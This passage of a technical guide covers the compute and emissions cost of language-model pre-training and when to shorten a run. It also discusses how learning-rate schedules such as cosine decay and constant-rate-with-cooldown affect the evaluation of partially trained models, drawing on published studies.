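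On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in run length may slow sooner because developers want to try out new ideas quickly. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20 per cent a year through 2030. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, power then has to grow faster, by a factor of about 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8 a year. Epoch AI forecasts a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, which would bring the largest runs to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030. Compute would instead grow more slowly if developers can't add chips fast enough to make up for the slower growth in run length.

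### The forecast that emissions would shrink

In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of machine-learning training would level off and then fall within the decade, "if all ML communities embrace these best practices". They named four practices:

- choosing more efficient model designs, which cuts compute by a factor of 5 to 10
- using chips built for machine learning, which improves performance per watt by 2 to 5 times
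- training in efficient cloud data centres, which cuts energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2
- choosing locations with clean electricity, which cuts emissions by a factor of 5 to 10

Their evidence came from actual models. A 2021 successor to the original transformer, trained on Google's newest chips at the time in a data centre with clean power, matched the quality of the 2017 model on ordinary equipment with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon. Google's GLaM outperformed GPT-3 with 2.8 times less energy, on a grid about 5 times cleaner, so it emitted about 14 times less carbon. Machine learning used a steady 10 to 15 per cent of Google's electricity in the weeks they sampled in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

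This was a reasonable argument against simply extending the trends of the time, but a steady share of a growing total also grows, and the paper itself reports that Google's overall energy use was rising.

The part about efficiency proved correct. Leading chips deliver about ten times as much computation per watt as a decade ago, according to Stanford HAI, and Ostrovsky reports that the money and energy needed to train a model of a given ability are falling rapidly. The larger Olmo 3 model took more than three times the compute of GPT-3, yet its pre-training emitted about 470 tonnes, compared with 552 for GPT-3.

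The energy use and emissions of the largest runs have grown, however. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's emissions is about 280 times GPT-3's. Grok 4's 310 GWh would have been 13 to 20 per cent of the electricity that Google used for all its machine learning in 2020, if the sampled weeks were typical. The forecast covered training across the whole field, and developers publish too little to add up that total, but it is very unlikely to have levelled off when the largest runs have grown this much. The decade has four years left, and Epoch AI's projections for 2030 point to further growth.

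xAI ran its chips largely on gas generators instead of looking for a clean grid, but that explains only part of the growth in emissions. Grok 4 would have emitted about 27,000 tonnes on the Oklahoma electricity that Google used for GLaM, at 0.088 kg per kilowatt-hour. That is more than 80 per cent less, but still about 50 times as much as GPT-3.

AI development budgets have grown by around 2 to 3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and developers have used cheaper computation to train much larger models. This contradicts Patterson and colleagues' suggestion that budget limits would encourage efficiency and help hold down energy use.

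## Decide whether to train on fewer tokens than planned

Training on half the tokens takes roughly half the compute, energy and money, but the model will be weaker. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the developer wants the model itself or only wants to learn something from training it.

### Reasons for a partial run

Training every candidate design in full is impractical. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) describes how one team used small models to choose among designs. Noor is a family of Arabic language models with up to 13 billion parameters, from institutions in Abu Dhabi and France. Before the main training, the team trained models with 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 10 to 30 billion tokens each. It used them to compare ways of cutting text into tokens, data mixtures and model designs, and to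 predict how performance would grow with size.

Even the largest combination, 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, takes 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 2 per cent of what the largest Noor model needs for its 150 billion tokens. The experiments used 16,800 A100-hours in total, compared with about 60,000 for the four final models.

This kind of screening requires treating every design equally, which includes giving each one a learning-rate schedule planned for the short run. It also depends on designs ranking the same at full size as they do in small models, which they sometimes don't.

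Testing hardware and code takes far fewer tokens. Morrison and colleagues (2025) needed only the first 300 logged steps of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to trace large swings in GPU power to checkpoints, because the GPUs were almost idle each time the software saved one. The team has since made saving faster. A test like this needs the full-size model on the full number of chips, because smaller set-ups can hide network delays. The learning rate doesn't matter, since the model's scores aren't being tested.

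Some developers publish results for a model that is still in training. SHARE is a family of models for the social sciences and humanities, built mainly at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Its larger version has 14 billion parameters and a training budget of 630 billion tokens. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *SHARE* in April, after it had trained on 96 billion tokens (15 per cent of the budget), to collect suggestions for the remaining stages.

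They tested it on 275 recent research abstracts. In each, the model had to choose between two words that fit the grammar equally well, such as "positive" and "negative", so that only knowledge of the subject would help.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 81.8% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 78.2% |
| SHARE, unfinished | 14 billion | 96 billion | 77.1% |
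| OLMo 2, intermediate checkpoint | 13 billion | 168 billion | 74.9% |

Partial runs can also be used to compare models trained on a similar number of tokens, as with the checkpoint in the last row. Without it, the table would show only that SHARE trails models with 40 to 100 times as much training. The comparison was possible only because the developers of OLMo 2 published their checkpoints.

SHARE leads the checkpoint by six abstracts out of 275. Correcting for answers that are more common widens the lead to 16 abstracts, or about 6 percentage points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The result is encouraging for a model at 15 per cent of its budget, but it does not establish that SHARE learns faster.

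An interim report needs to state the planned budget, the tokens used so far and anything unusual about them. Gonçalves and colleagues give all three. They moved from a commercial cloud to a Dutch supercomputer partway through without removing the text the model had already seen, so some of the 96 billion tokens are repeats.

They also made some early safety checks. When given the openings of texts from the training data, the models did not reproduce the rest, apart from standard headers and disclaimers. When asked how to increase crime in Rotterdam, versions with some post-training listed ways to reduce it. If an unfinished model reproduces protected text or gives dangerous help, the developer finds out before paying for the rest of the run. But a model that does neither may still do so once it is finished. SHARE is due to pass through all its training text twice, which will give it more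 opportunity to memorise.

### How much of the total a shorter run can save

The remaining reason is to cut cost and emissions, but a large saving on one run can be a small share of the whole project's compute. Halving the pre-training of the larger Olmo 3 model would have saved about 525,000 GPU-hours, only 6 per cent of the 8.34 million that Morrison and colleagues counted for the project. The final runs of all the Olmo 3 models took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development took the other 6.85 million, mostly for experiments with settings and data and for failed runs.

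Other projects divide their compute very differently. The last column of the table gives each project's total compute as a multiple of the compute used for its final runs.

| Project | Final runs' share | Share of what | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | research compute spending | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | research compute spending | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | research compute spending | 4.4 |
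| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours, without data generation | 5.6 |
| Earlier OLMo models | 66% | emissions from electricity | 1.5 |
| BLOOM | 37% | project emissions | 2.7 |
| Moshi | 4% | project emissions | 25 |
| Noor | 70% | electricity, including data storage | 1.4 |

The company figures are in dollars. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from investor documents that the company prepared in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. It estimated that the final runs of the released models cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the total, and counted the trial runs that prepared for them as research. If OpenAI had spread the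 research cost over three years, the final runs' share would be about 8 per cent.

Denain and Wu took the research spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' stock-market listing documents, so those figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. The cost of the final runs is less certain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would make up 12.2 per cent of MiniMax's research spending, which is too low because that spending still includes the work on those models.

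The final runs' share of spending also understates their share of FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than a large run does, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP.

The shares for BLOOM and Moshi come from *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues. Moshi is a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch, which helps explain why its final run's share is so small. Bashir and colleagues estimate that a project with a well-understood design emits two to three times as much as its final run, and a project with a novel design up to 25 times as much.

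They also give development's share for the earlier OLMo models as 50 per cent, which is a misreading. The 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues found that development emitted about half as much as the final runs, 159 tonnes against 312, so its share of the total was about a third. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, repeats the mistake when it compares Olmo 3's 82 per cent with an earlier "~50%". The 82 per cent is a share of GPU-hours. By that measure, development of the earlier models took 680,000 of 1.65 million hours, or 41 per cent, so the share doubled between the two generations.

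Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of training stages, because each stage needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5 per cent of the GPU-hours in pre-training but more than 91 per cent in every stage of post-training. A smaller token budget saves compute in pre-training, the only stage where the final run is a large part of the total.

For Olmo 3, cutting a tenth of the development compute would have saved 685,000 GPU-hours. Halving the larger model's pre-training would have saved less. A smaller final run also doesn't guarantee lower total compute. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's research compute spending was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures.

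### What the missing tokens are worth

A developer can estimate how much quality a shorter run gives up before starting it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses at the end of training:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size. The last term is the loss added by limited training, and it is the only term that more tokens reduce.

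For a model with 70 billion parameters and a budget of 1.4 trillion tokens, as for Chinchilla, the formula gives the following losses.

| Tokens | Share of budget | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 10% | 2.084 |
| 350 billion | 25% | 2.014 |
| 700 billion | 50% | 1.972 |
| 1.4 trillion | 100% | 1.937 |
| 2.8 trillion | 200% | 1.908 |

Each doubling of the tokens cuts the last term by about 18 per cent, so each successive doubling lowers the loss by less while the compute doubles. Going from 350 to 700 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.042, and going from 700 billion to 1.4 trillion lowers it by 0.035. The fully trained model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 14.4 per cent, and the half-trained one gives it 13.9 per cent.

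The fair comparison for the shortened run is with the best model that the same compute could have produced, even though a difference of 0.035 looks small for half the compute. You can use the formula to find that model by trying different model sizes (N) and adjusting the number of tokens (D) to keep N × D the same.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 |
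| 70 billion | 0.7 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.972 |
| 24 billion | 2.0 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.957 |
| 20 billion | 1.7 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.972 |

A 24-billion-parameter model trained with half the planned compute reaches a slightly lower loss than the large model trained on half its tokens. A 20-billion-parameter model could match the large model's halfway loss with only 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30 per cent less than the large model uses to get there. The smaller models are also cheaper to use, because generating each token takes about a third of the arithmetic. A developer can use the partial run to judge the large model's progress, but it does not produce the best model for the money.

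The exact sizes are much less certain than the comparison. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the longest runs about 500 billion tokens, so all four rows of the table are extrapolations. The published constants also fit poorly with other results in the same paper. At nearly the full compute of the first row, they give an ideal size of about 33 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues projected 40 billion from the formula, and another of their methods supports roughly 60 billion. For the halved compute, that method gives about 44 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The formula gives this model a loss of 1.962, which is lower than 1.972, so a smaller model still does better, but by less.

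The advantage disappears for models with very long training. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the larger Olmo 3 model on about 170. Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than is best for a fixed training budget, because a small model trained this way is cheaper to run. Morrison and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1 trillion tokens and later ones on 2 trillion and then 15 trillion.

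For the larger Olmo 3 model, the formula predicts that halving the tokens would raise the loss from 1.910 to 1.934. Halving the number of parameters and keeping all the tokens would save the same compute and raise the loss to 1.939. Cutting tokens is therefore at least as good a way to save compute here. These loss estimates are rougher than those for Chinchilla, because Olmo 3 trained on different data.

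SHARE, by contrast, still has most of its improvement ahead at 96 billion tokens. The formula predicts that the remaining 534 billion will lower the loss by another 0.14, four times the reduction from the second half of Chinchilla's training.

All these predictions assume that the learning rate follows a schedule planned for the number of tokens the model actually receives. A model stopped in the middle of a longer schedule will do worse than the formula predicts unless it gets a cooldown.

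### The case for finishing the run

If a developer trains on half the tokens and then trains the full model from the beginning, the two runs together use 1.5 times the compute of the full run alone. The short run reduces expected compute only if it is likely enough to lead the developer to cancel the full run.

Suppose the short run uses a fraction f of the full compute, and the developer will cancel the full run with probability p. The expected compute, as a multiple of the full run, is

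f + (1 − p)

This is less than 1 only if p is greater than f. If the short run uses a quarter of the tokens, it saves compute on average only if the chance of cancelling is above 25 per cent.

A run that can continue from its last checkpoint has much better odds. If the developer sets it up for the full budget, pauses it at fraction f and then either cancels or resumes, the expected compute is

f + (1 − p) × (1 − f) = 1 − p × (1 − f)

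This is below 1 whenever there is any chance of cancelling. With f at 25 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of cancelling, the resumable run takes 0.85 times the full compute on average and the separate short run 1.05 times. For a run the size of Olmo 3's larger pre-training, that is a difference of about 210,000 GPU-hours. The resumable run has small overheads, because the developer may need to run a cooldown on a copy of the checkpoint to get a fair score, and the chips may sit idle while people decide whether to continue.

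Partial runs save compute when a developer would otherwise train several designs in full. Training eight designs on a tenth of the tokens each uses 0.8 of a full run's compute, and training the winner in full brings the total to 1.8, against 8 for training every design. But a developer who would otherwise have picked one design on judgement would have used only 1. The extra 0.8 is used to make a better choice, and it is wasted if the early ranking is wrong.

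Early ranking is most likely to be wrong for methods that help late in training. For example, under the formula, if a 24-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model are trained with the same compute, the smaller one has the lower loss up to about 10²⁴ FLOP and the larger one does after that. A developer who plans to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but compares the two at 3 × 10²³ will choose the wrong one. Similarly, a test that leaves out the last phase of a run, when the learning rate is low, will underrate a design that helps only in that phase.

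A half-trained model is also of little use. It takes as much compute to run as the finished one, because it has the same number of parameters, but it gives worse answers. For a popular model, the emissions from use soon exceed those saved by training on fewer tokens. In simulations by Morrison and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model matched its training emissions after about 21 billion requests if a GPU handled them in large batches, and after about 1 billion if they arrived once a second. They estimate that some popular systems could reach this many requests in weeks to months. These counts include only the GPU's emissions, so the true break-even points are lower. At that scale, cutting a fifth of the training tokens saves very little of a model's lifetime emissions.

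A shorter run lowers total emissions only if the developer also rents fewer chip-hours or leaves the freed chips idle, because other work on those chips would use about as much electricity.

### A rule for deciding

The choice turns on what the developer will do with the result.

1. If the full run will go ahead whatever the result, the developer should evaluate intermediate checkpoints. They cost almost nothing beyond the storage and the tests, and a separate short run would only add compute.
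2. If the result could cancel the run, the developer should set it up so that it can resume, and write down beforehand which score would end it. A separate short run makes sense only when the chance of cancelling is greater than the share of compute it uses, or when several designs are competing for one full run.
3. If the developer wants the best model for a smaller budget, the model should be small enough to train properly on that budget. The exception is a model already due for far more tokens per parameter than the formula recommends, where cutting tokens costs about as little quality as cutting size.
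4. If the aim is to cut emissions, the developer should first add up the whole project. Where development takes several times as much compute as the final run, as for Olmo 3, dropping or shortening experiments will usually save more than shortening the final run.

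## Set the learning rate for a run that will be evaluated early

A run that stops midway through its schedule still has a high learning rate, so anyone who compares it with a finished model may mistake an effect of the schedule for a weakness in the partially trained model.

### Why the loss falls late

Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate after the warm-up is

rate at step t = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ T))

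T is the planned number of steps. With the usual minimum of a tenth of the peak, the learning rate is still 55 per cent of the peak halfway through the run and 23 per cent three quarters of the way through.

A high rate keeps the loss up because each step relies on a single batch of text. The batch is only a sample, so the step contains random error, and the learning rate multiplies that error. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, use a simplified model of this process. For a single parameter close to its best value, each step gives

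new error ≈ (1 − η × h) × old error + η × noise

Here η is the learning rate and h measures how sharply the loss curves around the best value. The first term shrinks the error and the second adds to it. At a constant learning rate, the two effects eventually balance, leaving an excess loss of about η × s² ÷ 4, where s is the typical size of the noise. Halving the learning rate halves this excess loss, but the first term then shrinks the error more slowly. A good schedule keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it at the end.

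If lowering the learning rate helps because of noise, it should help less with larger batches, which are less noisy. Meterez and colleagues tested this on a model with 150 million parameters by raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 sequences. With the larger batch, a constant rate combined with an averaging method described below generally gave a lower loss than a cosine schedule at all but the shortest run length.

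### Matching the schedule to the length of the run

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much a schedule that is too long hurts performance. They trained for a fixed number of steps with cosine schedules planned for 1 to 5 times that number. The right-hand column below follows from the cosine formula.

| Planned length ÷ actual length | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
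| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

Performance dropped clearly when the learning-rate schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the actual run. Their main experiments support this. They trained each model size with four schedule lengths, and at each level of compute the run with the lowest loss was always in the last 15 per cent of its schedule. A loss measured in the middle of a long schedule is therefore higher than a run scheduled for that number of tokens would reach. This error also distorted earlier formulas for how loss depends on model size and data.

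A cosine run is hard to extend as well as to cut short. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) warns against extrapolating the steep drop in loss at the end of the run. The falling learning rate causes that drop, and afterwards the rate is too low for much further progress. Raising it again makes the loss jump, and training recovers only slowly.

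### What the gap looks like in test scores

Loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Qi and colleagues compared short runs with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run and measured the effect in test scores, shown here in full as percentages of correct answers. The two mathematics levels are the easiest in the MATH set.

| Model | Reasoning and science | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, any of 16 |
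|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, short run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, short run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints score lower and also give a false picture of progress. With sixteen attempts, the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solves fewer problems than the one at 20 billion, at both levels, while the short runs barely change. A developer who followed only the checkpoints might conclude that the extra text had made the model worse at mathematics.

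Qi and colleagues explain that the checkpoints are taken before the learning rate has decayed and before the data repeats, so they miss part of the training that a complete short run includes. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but the learning rate is the more likely cause because the result fits what Hoffmann and colleagues found when they changed only the schedule.

The single-attempt scores are weak evidence. Level 1 has 437 test problems, so scores of 2.75 and 2.52 per cent mean twelve and eleven correct answers. With sixteen attempts, the scores at 40 billion tokens are about 78 and 41 problems, a gap that is much harder to explain by chance in the test. But each score comes from one training run, and two runs with the same settings can also differ.

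### A constant rate with a cooldown

The usual remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short cooldown at the end. Researchers often call this schedule warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. It has three phases:

- warm-up: rate = peak × (step ÷ warm-up steps)
- constant phase: rate = peak
- cooldown: rate = peak × f(x)

Here x is the share of the cooldown already completed, and f falls from 1 to 0. A linear cooldown uses f = 1 − x. A square-root cooldown uses f = 1 − √x, which falls faster at first. Halfway through, the learning rate is 50 per cent of the peak with a linear cooldown and 29 per cent with a square-root cooldown.

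The developer doesn't need to know when the run will end until the cooldown starts. The developer can also start a cooldown later from any checkpoint saved during the constant phase, and get a finished model for that token count.

Hägele and colleagues tested whether a constant learning rate with a cooldown produces worse models than a cosine schedule. They first trained models with 210 million parameters on a 6-billion-token selection of web text, code, papers and other sources. The cosine schedule fell to a tenth of its peak, and the constant rate had a linear cooldown over the last 20 per cent of steps. They tried several peak rates for each schedule, and the best runs of each reached almost the same loss at every training length tested. The best constant rate was about half the best cosine peak, so a developer who switches schedules has to adjust the rate too.

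They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion and 460 billion tokens and averaged its scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Schedule | 100 billion tokens | 460 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 46.26 | – |
| Cosine to zero | 45.88 | 48.03 |
| Constant, 20% linear cooldown | 46.20 | 47.92 |
| Constant, 20% square-root cooldown | 46.23 | – |
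| Constant, 10% linear cooldown | – | 47.98 |
| Constant, 5% square-root cooldown | – | 47.91 |
| Constant, 5% linear cooldown | – | 47.84 |

The gap between 46.23 and 46.26, like most of the others, is far too small to mean anything because the team cut the larger tests to 1,000 questions. The two schedules also reached matching losses with 8 billion parameters, but that run covered only 12 billion tokens. The team cautions that a high learning rate over a very long run can make training unstable for larger models.

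Scores on some tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, rose noticeably when the cooldown began, while others hardly changed. A checkpoint taken before the cooldown can therefore understate some abilities more than others, and a single correction factor won't fix its scores.

The team also mixed the model's parameters from before and after the cooldown in varying proportions. The loss fell smoothly as the mix shifted towards the parameters from after the cooldown. This suggests that the cooldown moves the model to the bottom of a loss valley it is already in, so a score taken after the cooldown is a fair measure of what the earlier training achieved.

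Using one constant-rate run with cooldowns saves a lot of compute in studies that need many token counts. Hägele and colleagues trained eight model sizes, from 33 million to 360 million parameters, at three lengths each. One constant-rate run per size, with a cooldown for each length, took half the compute of separate cosine runs. They estimate that the same approach would have cut the compute for Hoffmann and colleagues' models from 5.59 × 10²³ to 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP.

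### How long the cooldown should be

A cooldown of 20 per cent of the run is a safe default. In Hägele and colleagues' tests on a model with 124 million parameters, the cooldown schedule overtook cosine when cooldown took between 10 and 20 per cent of the steps, and longer cooldowns helped little. In a run of 200,000 steps, 10,000 cooldown steps, or 5 per cent, almost matched cosine. The result may depend on the absolute number of cooldown steps, in which case a longer run can use a smaller share of its steps for cooldown.

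Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) report broadly consistent results in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, with similar final performance for cooldowns of 8 to 12 per cent. They also found that the loss sometimes jumps at a high constant rate, and that a cooldown started before the loss recovers typically ends with a loss at least 0.01 higher. A developer should therefore check the loss curve before choosing the checkpoint to cool down.

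*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives results that look more sensitive to length:

| Schedule | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| Constant rate, no cooldown | 3.188 |
| 10% cooldown | 3.234 |
| 20% cooldown | 3.125 |
| 30% cooldown | 3.172 |

The table is too rough to support the report's conclusion that the length of the cooldown is critical. A 10 per cent cooldown gave a higher loss than no cooldown, which contradicts the other studies. All five losses are whole multiples of 1/64, rounded to three decimals, as they would be if the software had stored them in a coarse 16-bit format. Cosine and the 20 per cent cooldown have the same recorded loss, but their actual losses could therefore differ by up to about 0.016.

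The shape of the cooldown matters less than having one. Hägele and colleagues got a lower loss from the square-root shape than from the linear one, and the advantage grew with the length of the run. *WSM* (2025) compared shapes at a larger scale, starting from a checkpoint of the model Ling-lite after 7 trillion tokens and training for another 100 billion. The square-root shape again gave the best test scores. But Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found no special benefit from the square root. They got results equal to or slightly better than those of the square-root shape when they dropped the rate at once to 70 per cent of its constant value and then lowered it linearly.

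To fairly measure how far a model had come at a given token count, a developer should cool it down on the same data mixture as before. Developers often switch to better data in the last phase, however. For *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, the team lowered the rate linearly to zero over the last 10 per cent of pre-training while raising the share of high-quality text. The loss fell sharply, and the team attributes the drop to the new mixture, because such text is easier to predict.

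### The best peak rate depends on the length too

Even with a constant learning rate and a cooldown, the best rate depends on the planned length of the run, and is lower for longer runs. Meterez and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the best rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the run length, so a run four times as long would need about half the rate.

Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, measured the effect. They chose a rate for a constant schedule in a short test of 5,000 steps and then used it for runs of up to 60,000 steps. Their alternative lets the rate fall slowly throughout the main phase:

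rate = c ÷ √(t + 5,000)

The constant c comes from the same short test, and the last 20 per cent of the run is again a linear cooldown. By step 48,000, when the cooldown of the longest run begins, the rate is 43 per cent of its value at step 5,000. This schedule matched or beat the constant one at every length, and reached the same loss with up to 10 per cent less compute. The rate in the main phase does not depend on the planned end of the run, so a developer can still branch off a cooldown at any point.

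### Averaging parameters instead of cooling down

Even a short cooldown takes compute. The main alternative researchers have tried is weight averaging, which averages the parameters over many recent steps. The random errors of the individual steps partly cancel, much as they do when the learning rate falls. Averaging needs memory for another copy of the model but almost no extra arithmetic.

Hägele and colleagues averaged model weights over windows of 500 steps or more, and windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. Averaging lowered the loss of a constant-rate run considerably, but not to the level reached after a cooldown. It worked better on a long cosine run, where the averaged models largely matched the losses of shorter cosine runs planned to end at those points. A developer whose cosine run is already under way can therefore measure its progress better by averaging weights than by testing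 a single checkpoint.

Meterez and colleagues got closer by averaging parameters over a window that grows during training. The influence of old parameters halves over a period equal to 4 per cent of the steps so far. They compared one constant-rate run with a series of cosine runs, each tuned for its own length. For the 150-million-parameter model, they picked the settings that worked best at 13 billion tokens and kept them until 106 billion. The loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run. For comparison, the second half of Chinchilla's training lowers the loss by about 0.035 under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. With 300 million parameters, the averaged run was better than cosine at every length from 26 billion tokens onwards.

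This is promising, but the models are tiny compared with current ones. The team also trained them without weight decay, a standard setting that continually shrinks the parameters and may change the result. Until someone repeats the test on a large model, a cooldown is the better-supported choice.

Schedule-free optimisers build averaging into the update rule and so need no decreasing rate. Hägele and colleagues tried one on the 210-million-parameter model. With one common choice of its two momentum settings, which control how much each update draws on earlier ones, the loss rose towards the end of training. With another choice the optimiser did very well, but the cooldown schedule still matched or beat it. The best settings may also depend on the length of the run, so the length may still have to be chosen in advance, which the method was meant to avoid.

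### What developers of released models do

Developers have not settled on one learning rate schedule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes cosine as the typical choice, and the Olmo 3 team used it. MiniLingua and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 were trained with a constant phase followed by a cooldown. The IMU-1 team chose this second schedule for their main run because they could continue training on new data from constant-phase checkpoints.

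*GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai's report on a large mixture-of-experts model, gives the clearest contrary result. In early experiments, models trained with a constant phase scored lower than models trained with cosine decay on MMLU and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The developers concluded that the constant phase left the models undertrained, but they published no scores, model sizes or peak rates for these experiments. They may have used a rate that suited cosine better, or the constant schedule may do worse at a scale that Hägele and colleagues didn't test. This is a reason for developers planning a very large model to try both schedules on a smaller one first.

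Some developers set the learning rate by hand. Gonçalves and colleagues reviewed the rate for SHARE, the unfinished model for the social sciences, after every five-day run on the supercomputer, and lowered it from 0.000158 to 0.0001 after the first. They worried that a cosine schedule would make poor use of text seen late in training. They describe no cooldown before the interim tests, so the scores at 96 billion tokens probably understate what a finished model with that budget would achieve.

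### A trillion-token run evaluated at 250 billion

The table compares three ways to find out how good a model is after 250 billion tokens of a planned 1-trillion-token run. The rental costs are for a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, at its measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU and a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The full run would cost about $283,000.

| Method | Extra tokens | Extra compute | Extra rental cost | Learning rate at the point of evaluation |
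|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the cosine run's checkpoint at 250 billion | none | 0% | none | 87% of the peak |
| Train a separate short run | 250 billion | 25% | $71,000 | fully decayed |
| Cool down a copy from the checkpoint at 200 billion | 50 billion | 5% | $14,000 | zero |

The third method works as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint at 200 billion tokens, and check that the loss has not just jumped.
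2. Copy it, and train the copy on 50 billion more tokens of the usual mixture while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero.
3. Test the copy, which has now trained on 250 billion tokens in total.
4. Continue the main run from the original checkpoint at its normal rate.

The 50-billion-token cooldown is 20 per cent of 250 billion tokens, which matches the default length. A 10 per cent cooldown would start at 225 billion tokens and add 2.5 per cent to the compute of the full run. The main run can follow either schedule, since the rate on a cosine curve is still 91 per cent of the peak at 200 billion tokens. The compute saved grows with the number of evaluations. Cooled copies at 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens together add 17.5 per cent to the compute of the full run, compared with 87.5 per cent for separate short runs at the same points.

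A cooled copy may still score slightly below the best possible short run, because the developer chose the peak learning rate for 1 trillion tokens. By the square-root rule, a run of 250 billion tokens would do best with a peak twice as high. Meterez and colleagues similarly found that settings chosen for four times a model's basic token budget did somewhat worse at the basic budget itself. A separate short run with its own tuned rate avoids this problem but takes five times as much compute.

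If the copy trains on the same chips as the main run, the main run has to wait. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) recommends resuming from the checkpoint before the cooldown, because raising the learning rate again can make the loss jump and the model forget some of what it has learned. The developer then discards the copy, so the compute used to train it does not advance the main run.

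Wen and colleagues suggest saving compute by continuing from the cooled copy at the old constant rate. In their tests, this did as well as, or slightly better than, resuming from the earlier checkpoint for the same total compute. The evaluation at 250 billion tokens would then add almost no compute, because the 50 billion cooldown tokens count towards the trillion. They also compared this method with repeated cosine cycles on models with 0.6 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.04 lower. However, the evidence is from small models, and a jump in the loss at the restart would affect the main run instead of a disposable copy. For an expensive run, using 5 per cent more compute for a separate copy is safer.

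## Compare a partial run with another model

A score from a partial run means little without another model's score to compare it with. The two models have usually trained on different numbers of tokens, often on different chips, so the evaluator has to choose what to hold equal. Both that choice and chance can determine which model looks better.

### What to hold equal

Suppose a developer is choosing between a dense model with 60 billion parameters and a sparse mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion active parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, the dense model has a loss of 2.00 and the sparse one 2.02, and both losses fall by 0.04 with each doubling of the tokens. The dense model runs H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and the sparse one runs them at 25 per cent because its chips spend more time exchanging data. Waiting chips draw less power, so an H100-hour uses 1.2 kWh for the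 dense model and 1.0 kWh for the sparse one, including the server and the building. These numbers are invented, but none is unusual.

The dense model's run of 1 trillion tokens ends at a loss of 2.000. The table compares this run with the sparse model when it uses the same amount of one resource at a time.

| Held equal | Amount | Tokens for the sparse model | Sparse model's loss | Better model |
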